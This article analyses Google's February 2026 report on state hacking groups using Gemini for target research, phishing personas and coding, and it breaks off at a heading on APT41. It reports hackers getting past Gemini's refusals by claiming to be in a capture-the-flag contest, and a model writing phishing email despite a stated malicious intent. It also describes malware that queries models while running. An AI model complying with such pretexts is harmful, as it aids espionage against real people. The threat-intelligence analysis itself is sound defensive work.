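# Google's February 2026 report on state hackers' use of Gemini

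## What Google published and how to read it

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) is a report on how hackers and propagandists misused AI tools, mainly Google's own Gemini models, in the last quarter of 2025. Its subtitle is *Distillation, Experimentation, and (Continued) Integration of AI for Adversarial Use*. GTIG, the Google unit that tracks hacking groups and influence campaigns, published it on 12 February 2026, on the eve of the Munich Security Conference, a yearly gathering of political and military leaders. The byline names only GTIG, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Embrace Gemini AI for Malicious Campaigns, Google Finds* also credits Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory. The joint credit is fair because DeepMind helped identify some of the misuse and used GTIG's findings to strengthen Gemini's defenses.

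GTIG announced five topics:

1. Model extraction, or distillation: companies and researchers question Gemini in bulk in order to train models of their own on the answers.
2. AI-augmented operations: hacking groups use Gemini to research victims and to write phishing messages, which trick people into giving up passwords or running malware.
3. Agentic AI: hackers show interest in agents, AI systems that carry out several steps with tools and little human direction.
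4. AI-integrated malware: programs such as HONESTCUE request code from Gemini while they run.
5. The underground "jailbreak" market: sellers advertise independent criminal AI models that turn out to run on commercial ones.

State-backed groups appear mainly under the second and third headings. The report also has a section on propaganda, which none of the five covers.

Google's wording about hackers and AI agents changed within a week. GTIG wrote in the report that hackers were "beginning to show interest" in building agents. On 18 February, its chief analyst, Hultquist (2026), told customers in *Cloud CISO Perspectives* that hackers had "begun to develop" them. The report's wording better fits the two examples that both texts give on this point, which are prompts that cast Gemini as a security expert and an attempt to build an AI tool for auditing code.

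### Language models and the stages of an attack

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to respond to whatever text a user gives it (the prompt). It can write an email in fluent Hebrew, a profile of a company's management or a working script. People use Gemini through a web page or an app, while other programs use it through an application programming interface (API), which lets software send a request and receive the answer without a person involved. A hacker using the chat page has to read each reply and act on it, but malware with access to the API can immediately run the code it receives on the victim's machine.

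GTIG sorts much of the misuse by the attack stage it serves. Google Cloud's *Targeted attack life cycle* divides a typical intrusion into eight stages, though not every attack follows the sequence exactly. Suppose a group wants a drone manufacturer's engine drawings. It looks up who works there and which of the firm's systems can be reached from the internet (initial reconnaissance). It sends an engineer a fake job offer with an attachment that runs malicious code on her computer (initial compromise). The code installs a backdoor, a hidden program that lets the attackers return (establish foothold). They capture an administrator's password (escalate privileges), work out which server holds the drawings (internal reconnaissance) and log in to it remotely (move laterally). In case someone finds the backdoor, they open a second way in through the company's remote-access service (maintain presence).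 Then they copy the drawings out (complete mission). Throughout, they direct their malware from outside servers, which security analysts call command and control.

A model can help at each point in that story without breaking into anything. *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (January 2025), from Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG), gives examples from late in the cycle. One Chinese group asked Gemini how to install an Outlook plug-in silently on every computer in a network, and for a command to find the addresses of the administrators on the server that controls logins. GTIG judged that such requests came from hackers who were already inside a network and wanted to get further.

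Use at "all stages" describes the range of help that hackers sought, not attacks that Gemini carried out from beginning to end. GTIG's February report describes only one group, UNC795 from China, as relying on Gemini throughout its entire attack lifecycle, but Gemini refused the group's requests that broke Google's rules.

### How Google names hacking groups

The group names in the February report come from Mandiant, a security firm that Google owns. APT stands for "advanced persistent threat". According to Infosecurity Europe's *What's in a Name?*, analysts assign an APT number once they confirm that a coherent group of hackers has state backing. The prefix TEMP marks a coherent group whose motives they cannot yet state with high confidence.

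UNC, short for "uncategorized", is the loosest label. Analysts use it for a cluster of related activity, linked for instance by recurring servers or web domains, that they have not merged into a named group. Collier and Ronis (2023), in *Navigating the Trade-Offs of Cyber Attribution*, give the example of the hackers behind the 2020 SolarWinds compromise. Mandiant soon published details about them under the label UNC2452, which let it warn others before it had settled who the attackers were. It merged the cluster into APT29, a Russian group, many months later.

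Analysts can know who sponsors a group and still give it an UNC number. Collier and Ronis point out that analysts may be highly confident that a Russian state sponsor is behind an operation but much less sure which Russian group carried it out. This is why GTIG can call UNC2970 a North Korean government-backed actor while leaving it uncategorized. UNC6418, by contrast, has no attribution.

Mandiant and Google's older Threat Analysis Group had each used their own names for hacking groups. In July, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Updated Cyber Threat Actor Naming System* (2026) replaced both sets with two-word names. The first word identifies the group, and the second gives its origin or type: CASTLE for China, ION for Iran, NEPTUNE for North Korea, RELIC for Russia, and COMET for criminals. Google still uses UNC for clusters in the early stages of investigation.

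| Name in February 2026 | GTIG's description in the report | Name in the list of July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| APT31 | Based in China | TIDE CASTLE |
| APT41 | Based in China; the activity is "likely associated" with the group | SPIRE CASTLE |
| APT42 | Backed by the Iranian government | CALANQUE ION |
| TEMP.Hex | Based in China | BASIN CASTLE |
| UNC795 | Based in China | Not listed |
| UNC2970 | Backed by the North Korean government | Not listed |
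| UNC6418 | Unattributed | Not listed |

### The two earlier reports

For the January 2025 report, GTIG looked for activity by hacking groups it already knew in the Gemini web application, and had analysts and language models review the prompts. It found state-backed groups from more than 20 countries, including over 20 groups from China, over 10 from Iran, nine from North Korea and three from Russia. Those four countries alone account for more than 40 groups, the total given in SC Media's *Google reveals Gemini AI use by more than 40 state-sponsored APTs*.

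The number of groups from a country is a poor guide to how much they used Gemini. Iranian groups used it most, although there were more Chinese groups, and one group, APT42, accounted for over 30 percent of the Iranian activity. GTIG separately counted information operations, which are coordinated campaigns to influence opinion by deceptive means. It found eight groups linked to Iran and three linked to China in this category, and the Iran-linked groups accounted for three quarters of its prompts.

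Most of the hackers asked Gemini for help with ordinary tasks such as fixing code, background research and translation. GTIG concluded that they were becoming more productive but had not developed novel capabilities. Their attempts to get around Gemini's safety rules were crude. They pasted in publicly available jailbreak prompts or repeated the same request, and Gemini refused.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025), dated 5 November, was more alarming. GTIG had found the first malware that queries a language model while it runs. One such program, PROMPTFLUX, queried Gemini and was still experimental. Another, PROMPTSTEAL, queried a different company's model and had already been used against Ukraine by the Russian state-backed group APT28. GTIG declared a "new operational phase of AI abuse" in which hackers no longer used AI just for productivity. That judgment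 concerns the malware. For groups that typed questions into Gemini, the report repeats GTIG's January conclusion in case after case: they gained productivity but no novel capabilities.

However, the hackers had become better at getting answers. When Gemini declined to help one China-linked group find weaknesses in a compromised system, the group said it was in a capture-the-flag contest, a practice hacking competition. Gemini then supplied information that could help someone exploit the system, and the group kept using the same excuse.

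Infosecurity Magazine opened its account of the February report with the news that many state-backed groups now use AI throughout the attack lifecycle, a claim that was already a year old. In February GTIG wrote that government-backed hackers were still using Gemini to improve "all stages of their operations", and gave examples that ran from researching targets and writing phishing messages to controlling malware and stealing data. The November report has the same sentence with the same examples in the same order, except that GTIG named North Korea, Iran and China in November and no country in February. The January 2025 report also has a highlighted line about Gemini supporting "all phases of the attack lifecycle", although the main text refers more cautiously to "several phases".

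### What was new in February

GTIG had better evidence of what hacking groups did after their prompts. It reported "direct and indirect links" between their questions to Gemini and real campaigns. For example, UNC6418 used Gemini to look for account credentials and email addresses, and shortly afterwards GTIG saw it send phishing messages to all of those accounts in a campaign aimed at Ukraine and the defense sector. TEMP.Hex used Gemini and other AI tools to compile information on individuals, some of them in Pakistan. GTIG saw no attack that followed directly from this research, but the group soon included similar targets in Pakistan in a campaign.

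The evidence is much stronger in the first case, because the same accounts appear in the prompts and in the attack, but GTIG does not know who those hackers work for. For a group that GTIG ties to a country, it links the prompts to the attack because the people researched resemble the people attacked. GTIG had reported a similar link in January 2025, when it noted that a North Korean group asked Gemini about organizations the group had tried to attack. But Google had detected those attacks first, so the questions were not evidence that Gemini had helped to prepare them.

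Distillation and HONESTCUE, the other main additions, have little to do with state hackers. GTIG found that private companies and researchers were behind the attempts to copy Gemini, and it has not connected HONESTCUE to any known group.

### No breakthrough, but "essential tools"

GTIG's overall verdict, in the report's opening summary, is that it had not yet seen state-backed hackers or information operations achieve "breakthrough capabilities that fundamentally alter the threat landscape". In the same paragraph, it calls language models "essential tools" for government-backed hackers, who use them to do technical research, choose targets and write phishing messages quickly.

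Both statements can be true, because a group may depend on Gemini every working day for research and translation that it could have done more slowly without it. In January 2025, GTIG compared generative AI, when used by skilled hackers, to Metasploit and Cobalt Strike, ready-made toolkits already common in cyberattacks. Such toolkits save labor and let weaker groups do what stronger ones already could.

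"Essential" is the less well supported of the two. GTIG shows frequent use (UNC795 used Gemini several days a week) but describes no operation that stalled when Google shut down a group's accounts. It also did not repeat its January 2025 counts, so readers cannot tell from the February report whether more groups were using Gemini than a year before, or whether the same groups were using it more.

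In its verdict, GTIG ruled out only a change to the whole threat landscape, so a state group could have gained a useful new technique without contradicting the verdict. GTIG had found no novel capabilities in January 2025, but by February 2026 it was describing experiments with novel capabilities in malware. Google left the verdict out of both Hultquist's newsletter and *Our new report details the latest ways threat actors are misusing AI* (2026), its short announcement for the general public.

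The February report also dated quickly. The next *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 11 May, described a move to "industrial-scale" use of AI. It also reported the first case of hackers having a zero-day exploit that GTIG believed was developed with AI. A zero-day exploit attacks a flaw still unknown to the software's maker. Those hackers were criminals, and GTIG did not think they had used Gemini. The September *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) was subtitled *From Prompting to Autonomy*, and the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) of 16 November was subtitled *Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold*. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, reported that on the same day GTIG attributed such an attack to hackers who used a system called exploit_agent.

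## How the North Korean group UNC2970 profiled defense and security companies

UNC2970 is a North Korean espionage group that breaks into companies by offering their employees fake jobs. Its hackers pose as recruiters for well-known firms, win a candidate's trust and then send a job description that comes with malware. In late 2025, GTIG found the group using Gemini for the research it does before making these offers.

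Mandiant has tracked UNC2970 since 2021. Its report *Stealing the LIGHTSHOW (Part One)* (2023) identifies the group, with high confidence, as TEMP.Hermit, a North Korean group active since at least 2013 that mainly attacks organizations in South Korea. Mandiant's *An Offer You Can Refuse* (Galli, Ion and colleagues, 2024) says only that the two groups' activities overlap. Both reports describe the link to North Korea as suspected. By February 2026, GTIG had dropped that qualification and called the group government-backed.

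Other firms use different names for much of this activity. Mandiant noted that the group's fake job offers overlap with what ClearSky, Proofpoint and Google had described as Operation Dream Job, and with the work of a group that Microsoft then called ZINC. The Hacker News (2026) treats UNC2970 as another name for the Lazarus Group. But many people use "Lazarus" loosely for any North Korean state hackers, so a news story about Lazarus may not be about UNC2970.

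GTIG describes UNC2970 as consistently focused on defense, but in 2022 the group also targeted media and technology companies in the United States and Europe. Mandiant suspected that one of those operations specifically targeted security researchers, which would help explain why the group later asked Gemini about cybersecurity companies.

Mandiant found that the group kept a set of LinkedIn accounts modeled on real people to pose as recruiters. The hackers started conversations there, then moved them to WhatsApp. In at least one case, they kept chatting after the victim had opened the malware and security software had detected it, and asked for screenshots of the detection.

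### From job offer to backdoor

In June 2024 Mandiant responded to an intrusion aimed at a multinational energy company. A supposed recruiter had approached the victim by email and WhatsApp about a job as vice president of business development. The job description's filename began with "BAE", the name of a large British defense company.

The hackers had copied a real job advertisement and cut two lines, one asking for experience in the US Air Force or something highly comparable and the other giving McLean, Virginia, as the preferred location. Galli and colleagues thought the group probably made such changes to fit the victim's background. The group's choice of senior posts also suggested to them that it wanted people with access to confidential information.

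The job description arrived in a password-protected ZIP archive, as an encrypted PDF that would open only in a PDF reader supplied with it. This gave the victim a reason to run a program sent by a stranger. The reader was a version of SumatraPDF, a free program whose code anyone can modify. The hackers had not found a flaw in it. They had altered one of the files that it loads, and the attack then ran as follows:

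1. The victim opens the PDF in the supplied reader. The altered file, which Mandiant calls BURNBOOK, decrypts the job description and displays it.
2. The PDF also contains a hidden backdoor, MISTPEN. BURNBOOK decrypts this too and runs it in the computer's memory.
3. BURNBOOK saves an encrypted copy of the backdoor to disk and creates a scheduled task, "Sumatra Launcher", which starts it again each day when the user logs in.
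4. MISTPEN contacts the hackers through Microsoft's cloud services and waits for instructions. Its main function is to download and run further programs.

The group was still improving these tools. An older version of MISTPEN received commands through the hacked websites of small businesses, including a construction company in Karachi. The newer BURNBOOK displays the job description only if the computer can reach Google's website. This check hinders analysts who open suspicious files on isolated machines.

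Galli and colleagues do not say what, if anything, the hackers stole, but they saw the infected computer connect to a university's hacked SharePoint site, probably to fetch more programs that left no trace on disk. The 2022 intrusions give a better idea of what can follow. Mandiant found one tool that took a screenshot every three seconds and another that recorded keystrokes. A third would unlock only on a computer with a particular manufacturer, model and version of startup software, so the hackers must have studied the victim's machine before building the tool.

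Nothing in the account of the 2024 campaign involves AI. The group could already find suitable people, choose a plausible employer and tailor a job advertisement to a candidate, so Gemini may have helped later, but it did not make this kind of attack possible.

### What the group looked up in Gemini

According to GTIG, UNC2970 used Gemini to gather open-source intelligence (information anyone can legally obtain) and profile "high-value targets" for its campaigns. The group searched for information on major cybersecurity and defense companies and mapped specific technical job roles and their salaries. GTIG thought this helped the hackers create convincing false identities and find "soft targets", people through whom they could get into a company.

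GTIG does not go through what each kind of information is good for, but the 2024 campaign suggests an answer.

A hacker posing as a company's recruiter has to know what the company makes, where it has offices and what sort of people it hires, because a candidate who already works in the industry would notice mistakes. The same facts help hackers decide which firms are worth breaking into. GTIG classes UNC2970's searches as target profiling, but in 2024 the group used a defense company's name to attack an energy company, so it may have looked up some of the firms in Gemini in order to impersonate them.

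Technical job titles and duties indicate which employees handle the systems or designs the hackers want. The hackers can also use the same terms in a fake job advertisement. If they know how a company divides its engineering work, they can invent a job that looks like the natural next step for a particular engineer.

The salary in a fake job offer has to be high enough for someone with a secure job to reply, but not so high that it reveals the deception. Pay also roughly indicates seniority, and seniority mattered to the group in 2024.

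If the hackers also have a profile of the individual, they can edit a job advertisement, as they did with BAE's, to remove any requirement the candidate does not meet. Gemini can collect all this information faster than a person reading company pages and job boards, particularly one working in a foreign language, but GTIG does not give a measure of the time saved.

GTIG does not name the companies or say how many people the group profiled. It also does not report that anyone received a job offer based on the research, or that the group broke into any of the companies. The evidence that the profiling led to an attack is weaker than for UNC6418 and TEMP.Hex, where GTIG saw a campaign against the same or similar people shortly afterwards. Nor does GTIG claim, in its paragraph on UNC2970, that Gemini wrote the group's messages or malware.

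### Why Gemini could hardly refuse

If someone asks Gemini what a radar engineer earns at a large defense contractor, the question could come from an engineer preparing to ask for a raise, a student choosing a course, a genuine recruiter or UNC2970. The right answer is the same for all of them, and nothing in the wording distinguishes UNC2970 from the others. GTIG acknowledged this problem when it wrote that the group's activity "blurs the distinction between routine professional research and malicious reconnaissance".

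If a model refused all such questions, it would fail many ordinary users and barely slow the hackers, who could find the answers on job sites and company websites. Looking at a whole series of prompts helps only a little. An account that asks about a company, then its engineering jobs, then the salary for each looks like it belongs to someone preparing to approach a candidate, but recruiters routinely do the same research.

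Other misuse gives a model more evidence of the user's intent. In November 2025 GTIG made a similar remark about the hackers who said they were in a capture-the-flag contest, whose prompts would have been benign coming from a real contestant. But those hackers needed a cover story, whereas UNC2970 could ask what engineers earn without lying about why. In May 2026 GTIG reported that a hacker had tried to find out the exact make and model of a prominent person's computer, and had asked an AI model for photographs of that person using it. It is much harder to think of an innocent reason for that request, so a model could reasonably decline it.

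UNC2970's questions were suspicious because of who was asking them. Google has to establish the user's identity from evidence outside the prompt, such as a link between the account and a group it already tracks. Once GTIG had made the connection, Google disabled the accounts and other assets involved. This approach works only after someone has identified the user, so a new account with no visible tie to the group would presumably get the same answers.

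The difficulty goes well beyond one group. GTIG wrote in May that attackers most commonly use language models as ordinary users do, for research and troubleshooting.

### Other North Korean groups: cryptocurrency and exploits

GTIG's November 2025 report described two other North Korean groups, whose requests to Gemini were easier to recognize as harmful.

UNC1069 steals cryptocurrency. It used Gemini to learn about cryptocurrency in general and to find out where wallet programs, which hold the keys to a person's coins, keep their data on a user's device. It also had the model write messages in Spanish, including work-related excuses and requests to reschedule meetings. GTIG took these as a sign that hackers can now approach victims whose language they do not speak well. Such messages seem as innocuous as a question about salaries, but the group's purpose was clear when it tried to get code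 for stealing cryptocurrency, and instructions disguised as a software update that would trick people into handing over their login details.

UNC1069 also sent its victims deepfake images and videos of real people in the cryptocurrency industry. The campaign urged victims to install a fake Zoom component that delivered a backdoor named BIGMACHO. GTIG presents the deepfakes as separate from the group's use of Gemini and does not say which tool made them, so they should not count as an example of Gemini's misuse.

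UNC4899 was more interested in software than in people. GTIG knows the group for supply chain attacks, in which hackers compromise a supplier to reach its customers. It used Gemini to write code, improve its tools and research exploits, which take advantage of flaws in programs. Its questions suggested to GTIG that it was preparing to attack modern web browsers and edge devices, the equipment that connects an organization's network to the internet. GTIG listed the case under attempts to develop novel capabilities but did not report a finished exploit. In May 2026, GTIG reported firmer evidence of such work by another North Korean group, APT45.

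The three groups used Gemini for quite different jobs. UNC2970's was the least technical and perhaps the most difficult for defenders, because it involved no malicious code or stolen password to detect.

### Recruitment lures in the defense industry and later in 2026

GTIG published a separate report in February 2026 on threats to the defense industry. According to The Hacker News, one of the report's four main themes was that North Korean and Iranian hackers approach employees directly and exploit the hiring process. GTIG listed UNC2970 for its Dream Job campaign against aerospace, defense and energy companies, and mentioned that the group used AI for reconnaissance. This repeats GTIG's own finding, so it is not independent confirmation.

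Hackers working for other countries also use fake recruitment. The Iranian group UNC6446 spread malware to aerospace and defense workers in the United States and the Middle East through programs that offered to build a résumé or run a personality test. Another group, UNC1549, ran job-offer campaigns in the style of Lazarus against the same industries in the Middle East. North Korea also has its own IT workers apply for jobs at foreign companies. The opening of GTIG's report, as republished by ThreatBeat, includes these workers in the same theme.

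Fake recruitment suits attackers partly because employers don't see much of the hiring process. Kovac reported in SecurityWeek that GTIG had warned that attackers increasingly use recruitment and target personal email and devices, where company security systems may not detect them. People seldom discuss outside job offers on their work accounts or with colleagues who might find the offers odd. In the 2024 case, the attackers sent the malicious archive over WhatsApp.

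The fake job offers continued through 2026. In August, TechRadar's *This North Korean recruitment scam was so convincing it even fooled Google* described an expanded Dream Job campaign against defense, aerospace and other firms, and attributed it to Lazarus. The hackers again used doctored PDFs and added a zero-day exploit, a new backdoor and fake websites that appeared at the top of search results. The methods and targets closely resemble UNC2970's, but the attribution to Lazarus is not enough to tell whether it was the same group.

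In September the United States, Japan, Germany and Australia warned about WaterPlum, a North Korean group that also poses as an employer but steals cryptocurrency as well as data. *International security agencies warn about North Korean hackers exploiting job seekers* (Starks, 2026) reports that the group had infected more than 30,000 devices worldwide. Its fake recruitment was on a much larger scale than the single edited advertisement of 2024.

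In February, GTIG tied UNC2970's use of Gemini only to the research behind its impersonation of recruiters. By November, Chinese and North Korean hackers were using AI platforms to analyze stolen information, spread through networks and impersonate recruiters, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *AI hacking tool used in US aerospace sector intrusion, Google says*.

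## How other groups researched victims and wrote phishing messages

UNC2970 asked Gemini about companies and jobs. Three other groups in the February report focused on particular people, organizations or accounts. Iran's APT42 asked Gemini to suggest whom it should pretend to be, China's TEMP.Hex compiled information on individuals and separatist organizations, and the unattributed UNC6418 looked for email addresses and credentials. GTIG saw UNC6418 attack the accounts it had researched, but has only circumstantial evidence that TEMP.Hex did the same. It describes no specific attack by APT42. Google disabled the assets it associated with all three groups.

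### How APT42 chose its false identities

APT42 is also called Charming Kitten and Mint Sandstorm. It has posed as media brands and sent phishing emails to Israeli journalists, cybersecurity professionals and computer science professors, according to The Record's *Nation-state hackers ramping up use of Gemini for target reconnaissance, malware coding*. Ynetnews's *Google: Iran expanding AI use in cyberattacks and influence operations* (2026) reports a suspected tie to the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a military force separate from Iran's regular army.

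In late 2025 the group used Gemini to look up the official email addresses of organizations. It researched potential business partners to find a believable reason to get in touch. It also gave Gemini a target's biography and asked for a persona or scenario that would get the target to engage.

With the biography request, APT42 could start with anyone it wanted to reach and have Gemini invent a suitable persona to contact them. If the biography described a retired diplomat who writes about Gulf shipping, for example, the model might propose a researcher organizing a panel on that subject. A hacker who always poses as a recruiter has to find people who might want a new job, or adjust the job to the person.

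According to GTIG's November 2025 report, APT42 often impersonated people from well-known organizations such as think tanks in its phishing messages, and its lures included event invitations, security technology and geopolitical discussions. These choices suit a group that targets journalists and professors, who regularly get invitations and questions from strangers.

The biography request was more suspicious than UNC2970's questions about salaries, because it combined a real person with an invented identity. But a salesperson preparing a pitch might ask for something similar, and GTIG does not quote the prompt or the answer. Some models have complied even when the purpose was obvious. In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (2025), researchers told Meta AI that their intent was malicious, and it wrote a phishing email without a refusal or a warning. They sent the email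 to elderly volunteers, some of whom clicked the link.

APT42 also used Gemini to translate into and out of local languages and to explain foreign phrases and references. The Record writes that the group translated phishing emails. GTIG did not say this in February, though in November it mentioned "articles and messages with specialized vocabulary". The difference matters a little because APT42 spies on Israeli defense and may also have used Gemini to translate material it wanted to read.

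GTIG concludes that AI "significantly" augmented the group's reconnaissance and social engineering (deceiving people into helping an attacker). But it gives no example of a person who received one of these messages, and APT42 was good at social engineering before it had Gemini. The best evidence that the model helped is that the group kept using it. APT42 appears in GTIG's reports of January and November 2025 and February 2026, and again in September 2026. By then, according to Ynetnews, the group was also using language models to develop attack infrastructure.

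Hultquist, GTIG's chief analyst, told The Record that Iran and North Korea had been early to use AI for social engineering, while Chinese groups were developing various uses for AI agents. He thought this made the countries hard to compare.

### APT42's "Data Processing Agent"

In November 2025, GTIG reported that APT42 had also tried to build a tool for searching personal data. The tool, called the "Data Processing Agent", was meant to turn plain-language questions into queries in SQL, the standard language for retrieving information from databases. The hackers wanted to use it to link a phone number to its owner, track a person's travel patterns and list people who shared certain attributes.

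A model needs a description of how the data is organized to write such queries, so the group gave Gemini the schemas, which describe a database's tables and columns. Suppose one table lists phone numbers with their owners' identity numbers, and another lists border crossings by identity number. A hacker asks where the owner of a certain phone has traveled since March. Because the schemas show that both tables have a column for identity numbers, the model can write a query that finds the phone in the first table, takes the owner's identity number and retrieves the matching trips from the second. The database then runs the query. The model needs only the schemas for this, so the group could have kept the personal records on its own computers, where Google couldn't see them.

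A competent programmer can write the same query by hand, so the tool would have been most useful to colleagues who cannot, such as those who choose targets. A recent trip or a phone number could help them invent a pretext for a message, but a security service could also use the same searches to follow someone without hacking anything.

GTIG says the group used Gemini to develop and test the tool, but doesn't say whether the group finished it, whose data the group had, or where that data came from. The schemas for several types of data suggest the group had a collection or expected to get one. As GTIG describes it, the tool is closer to a translator than to an agent, despite its name, because it turns each question into a query and does not plan a series of steps.

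### From research to targets: TEMP.Hex and UNC6418

TEMP.Hex is better known as Mustang Panda, the name SC Media uses. Besides researching individuals, it used Gemini and other AI tools to gather data on how separatist organizations in various countries are structured and operate. GTIG does not name the organizations. Hackers can use a list of an organization's leading members to choose whose email to read, but a government that watches separatists can also find such research useful in itself.

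GTIG does not explain how the targets of the group's later campaign in Pakistan resembled the people the group had researched. The research may have helped the group choose its targets. Or the group may already have had orders to spy on Pakistan that led to both the research and the campaign, in which case the campaign might have gone ahead in the same way without Gemini. The Record quoted GTIG's statement about similar targets but not GTIG's statement that it had seen no direct targeting as a result of the research, which made the link seem firmer than GTIG had claimed.

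UNC6418 clearly used its research in its phishing campaign, because it sent messages to the same accounts it had looked up. Gemini's contribution is harder to judge, since GTIG reports what the hackers looked for but not what they received. They probably got email addresses at most, which many organizations publish, because with working passwords they would have had little reason to send phishing messages to those accounts. GTIG also does not say that Gemini wrote the messages or that anyone fell for them.

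GTIG presents these cases as part of a shift in which language models let hackers move from research to attack faster and on a broader scale. That is plausible, but GTIG's only indication of speed in either case is the word "shortly", and it does not say how long the groups took before they had AI.

GTIG's May 2026 report describes hackers asking models for detailed organization charts of the finance, internal security and human resources departments of large companies, and for the companies' relationships with outside firms. With this information, an attacker can write to the few employees who have administrator rights or handle sensitive data, and pose as a supplier they already deal with.

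### Rapport-building phishing

GTIG uses the term "rapport-building phishing" for conversations in which a model helps the attacker win the victim's trust over several messages before the attacker sends anything malicious. The tactic of building trust first is older than the term. UNC2970 hackers posing as recruiters were already chatting with their victims in 2022.

Imagine that a professor receives an email from a think tank inviting her to speak at a conference. It contains no link or attachment, so an email filter has little to detect. She asks about the date and the other speakers and gets a prompt, well-informed answer, so the organizer no longer seems like a stranger. Two days later the organizer sends the program, which she is expecting by then. To open it, she has to log in on a page that steals her password.

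Security training has long taught people to look for poor grammar, awkward sentences and cultural mistakes. An attacker could always avoid these in a single email by hiring a translator or copying a genuine message. A conversation is harder, because the attacker cannot prepare for the victim's replies. The professor might make a joke, use an idiom or mention a dispute in her field, and a slow or clumsy answer could give the attacker away. A language model can explain her message and draft a reply in the same tone within seconds. APT42 asked Gemini about unfamiliar phrases and references, as one would expect of someone trying to keep up such a conversation.

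The professor could still notice warning signs that do not depend on language, such as an unfamiliar address or an unexpected login page, or call the think tank to ask whether the conference exists.

GTIG discusses APT42 and UNC2970 directly after introducing the term, but does not describe either group using a model to keep a conversation going. The closest example is in GTIG's November report, where the North Korean group UNC1069 had Gemini write excuses and requests to reschedule meetings. Such messages make sense only once a conversation has begun.

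Models can carry on such an exchange. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) examined romance-baiting, a fraud in which scammers slowly win a victim's affection and then propose a fake investment. Participants talked with a human or an AI partner without knowing that AI was involved. They trusted the AI partner more, and 46 percent of its requests succeeded, compared with 18 percent for the human operators. This suggests that an attacker could leave the whole conversation to a model. But a defense official whose employer has warned her about foreign spies may be harder to persuade than a lonely person looking for company.

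### What experiments have measured

Researchers in two recent studies sent people AI-written spear-phishing emails, which are tailored to the recipient, and counted how many clicked the link. *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) divided 101 participants into four groups. One was a control group, and the other three received personalized emails from human experts, from a fully automated AI tool, or from the tool with a person helping. The three kinds of personalized email drew clicks at about the same rate. But each group had only about 25 people, so one extra click changes a group's rate by about four percentage points, and the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference.

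Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, ran a far larger experiment, with 7,741 recipients, as part of a university's security training. They started with nothing but email addresses and automated the rest:

1. A program searches the web for the address and downloads the first five results.
2. A language model picks out what concerns that person and writes a short profile.
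3. Another model chooses a plausible sender and writes an email to suit the profile.

Each email cost about three cents. For comparison, the researchers sent generic phishing emails, some written by people and some by a model, and personalized emails they wrote by hand.

| Type of email | Clicked in Heiding and colleagues | Clicked in Czybik and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Control or generic | 12% | 3.9% |
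| Personalized by AI | 54% | 10.0% |
| Personalized by people | 54% | 24.2% |
| Personalized by AI with human help | 56% | Not tested |

In the larger study, personalization by AI raised the click rate to about two and a half times that of generic emails. People with a low or medium amount of public information clicked most often. *AI Goes Phishing*, a summary from BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute behind the study, suggests that the true effect is larger. The stronger of its two reasons is that the researchers used only simple models that they could run on their own machines. The other is that the participants had security training and knew they were in a study, but this probably lowered clicks on generic emails too, so it doesn't show that the advantage of personalization is larger.

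The two studies disagree about whether AI matches a skilled human, which is the comparison that matters for state hackers. Criminals who send the same email to thousands of people would gain a lot by having AI personalize it. But a group like APT42 already tailors its messages, and on Czybik and colleagues' figures it would get less than half as many clicks per email if a simple model wrote them. It could make up for that by sending more emails, since 240 automated ones would get about 24 clicks, as many as 100 handwritten ones, and would cost about seven dollars in total. Sending more emails is little help, though, to hackers who want one particular official's mailbox.

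Both experiments also stopped measuring once the recipient clicked. A state group still needs the victim to type in a password or run a program, and its targets often have reason to expect an attack. Neither experiment measured the extended conversation that makes rapport-building phishing effective.

APT42's way of working was closest to the version of Heiding and colleagues' experiment in which a person worked with the AI. That version got practically the same click rate as human experts working alone, which suggests that AI mainly saves a skilled group time. The group would still have to check the model's research, because the automated tool's profiles were accurate in 88 percent of cases and a wrong detail in a first message could lose them a target they had few chances to approach.

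## How Chinese and Iranian groups used Gemini for code and technical help

Hackers spend much of their time programming and running computer systems, and they get stuck like anyone else who does that work. Most of what GTIG describes in the later stages of an attack is help with everyday problems such as these:

- A script stops with an error. The hacker pastes the code and the error message into Gemini and asks for a correction.
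- A tool exists only in Python, and the victim's servers cannot run Python. The hacker asks for the same program in another language.
- A free tool looks useful, but its documentation is long or in a foreign language. The hacker asks what the tool does and how to run it.
- A company uses an outdated mail server. The hacker asks which publicly known flaws affect that version.

A website administrator could send almost the same requests, so a model often has little reason to refuse them.

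### UNC795, the regular user

GTIG wrote in February that the Chinese group UNC795 used Gemini several days a week to fix its code, do research and "generate technical capabilities" for its intrusions. TechNadu's *State-Backed Hackers Use Gemini AI for Cyberattacks Aimed at Cyber Espionage* adds that the group worked on web shells and scanners for servers that run PHP, a programming language used by many websites. A web shell is a small script that an attacker leaves on a server to run commands there remotely. A scanner checks servers for weaknesses.

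It is unclear how much of this Gemini wrote. TechNadu reports that the group "developed" the web shells and scanners. GTIG says the group's activity triggered safety systems, and that Gemini did not comply when the hackers tried to create capabilities that broke Google's rules. A web shell seems a more obvious thing to refuse than a scanner, since companies scan their own servers. GTIG does not say which requests Gemini refused or how many, but the group presumably found the other answers useful, since it used Gemini so often.

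UNC795 also used Gemini to create a code-auditing tool that would rely on AI. Code auditing means checking a program's source code for mistakes, including ones an attacker could exploit. Conventional scanning software is good at finding crashes and certain known kinds of error. In May 2026, GTIG described how language models can also infer what the programmer intended and find where the code does something else. Much of the software on PHP servers is open source, so a group with a good auditing tool could search many popular programs for flaws that affect thousands of websites.

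GTIG took the project as a likely sign of interest in AI agents, but did not report that the tool worked or found any flaws. A code auditor does not have to be an agent, because it could send each file to a model and collect the answers.

GTIG's report says that UNC795, a group based in China, used Gemini "multiple days a week", but does not say that Gemini wrote malware for the group. CyberScoop's *Google finds state-sponsored hackers use AI at ‘all stages’ of attack cycle* attributed this frequent use to a North Korean group and said the hackers had used Gemini to generate new malware code.

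### APT41 and other people's tools

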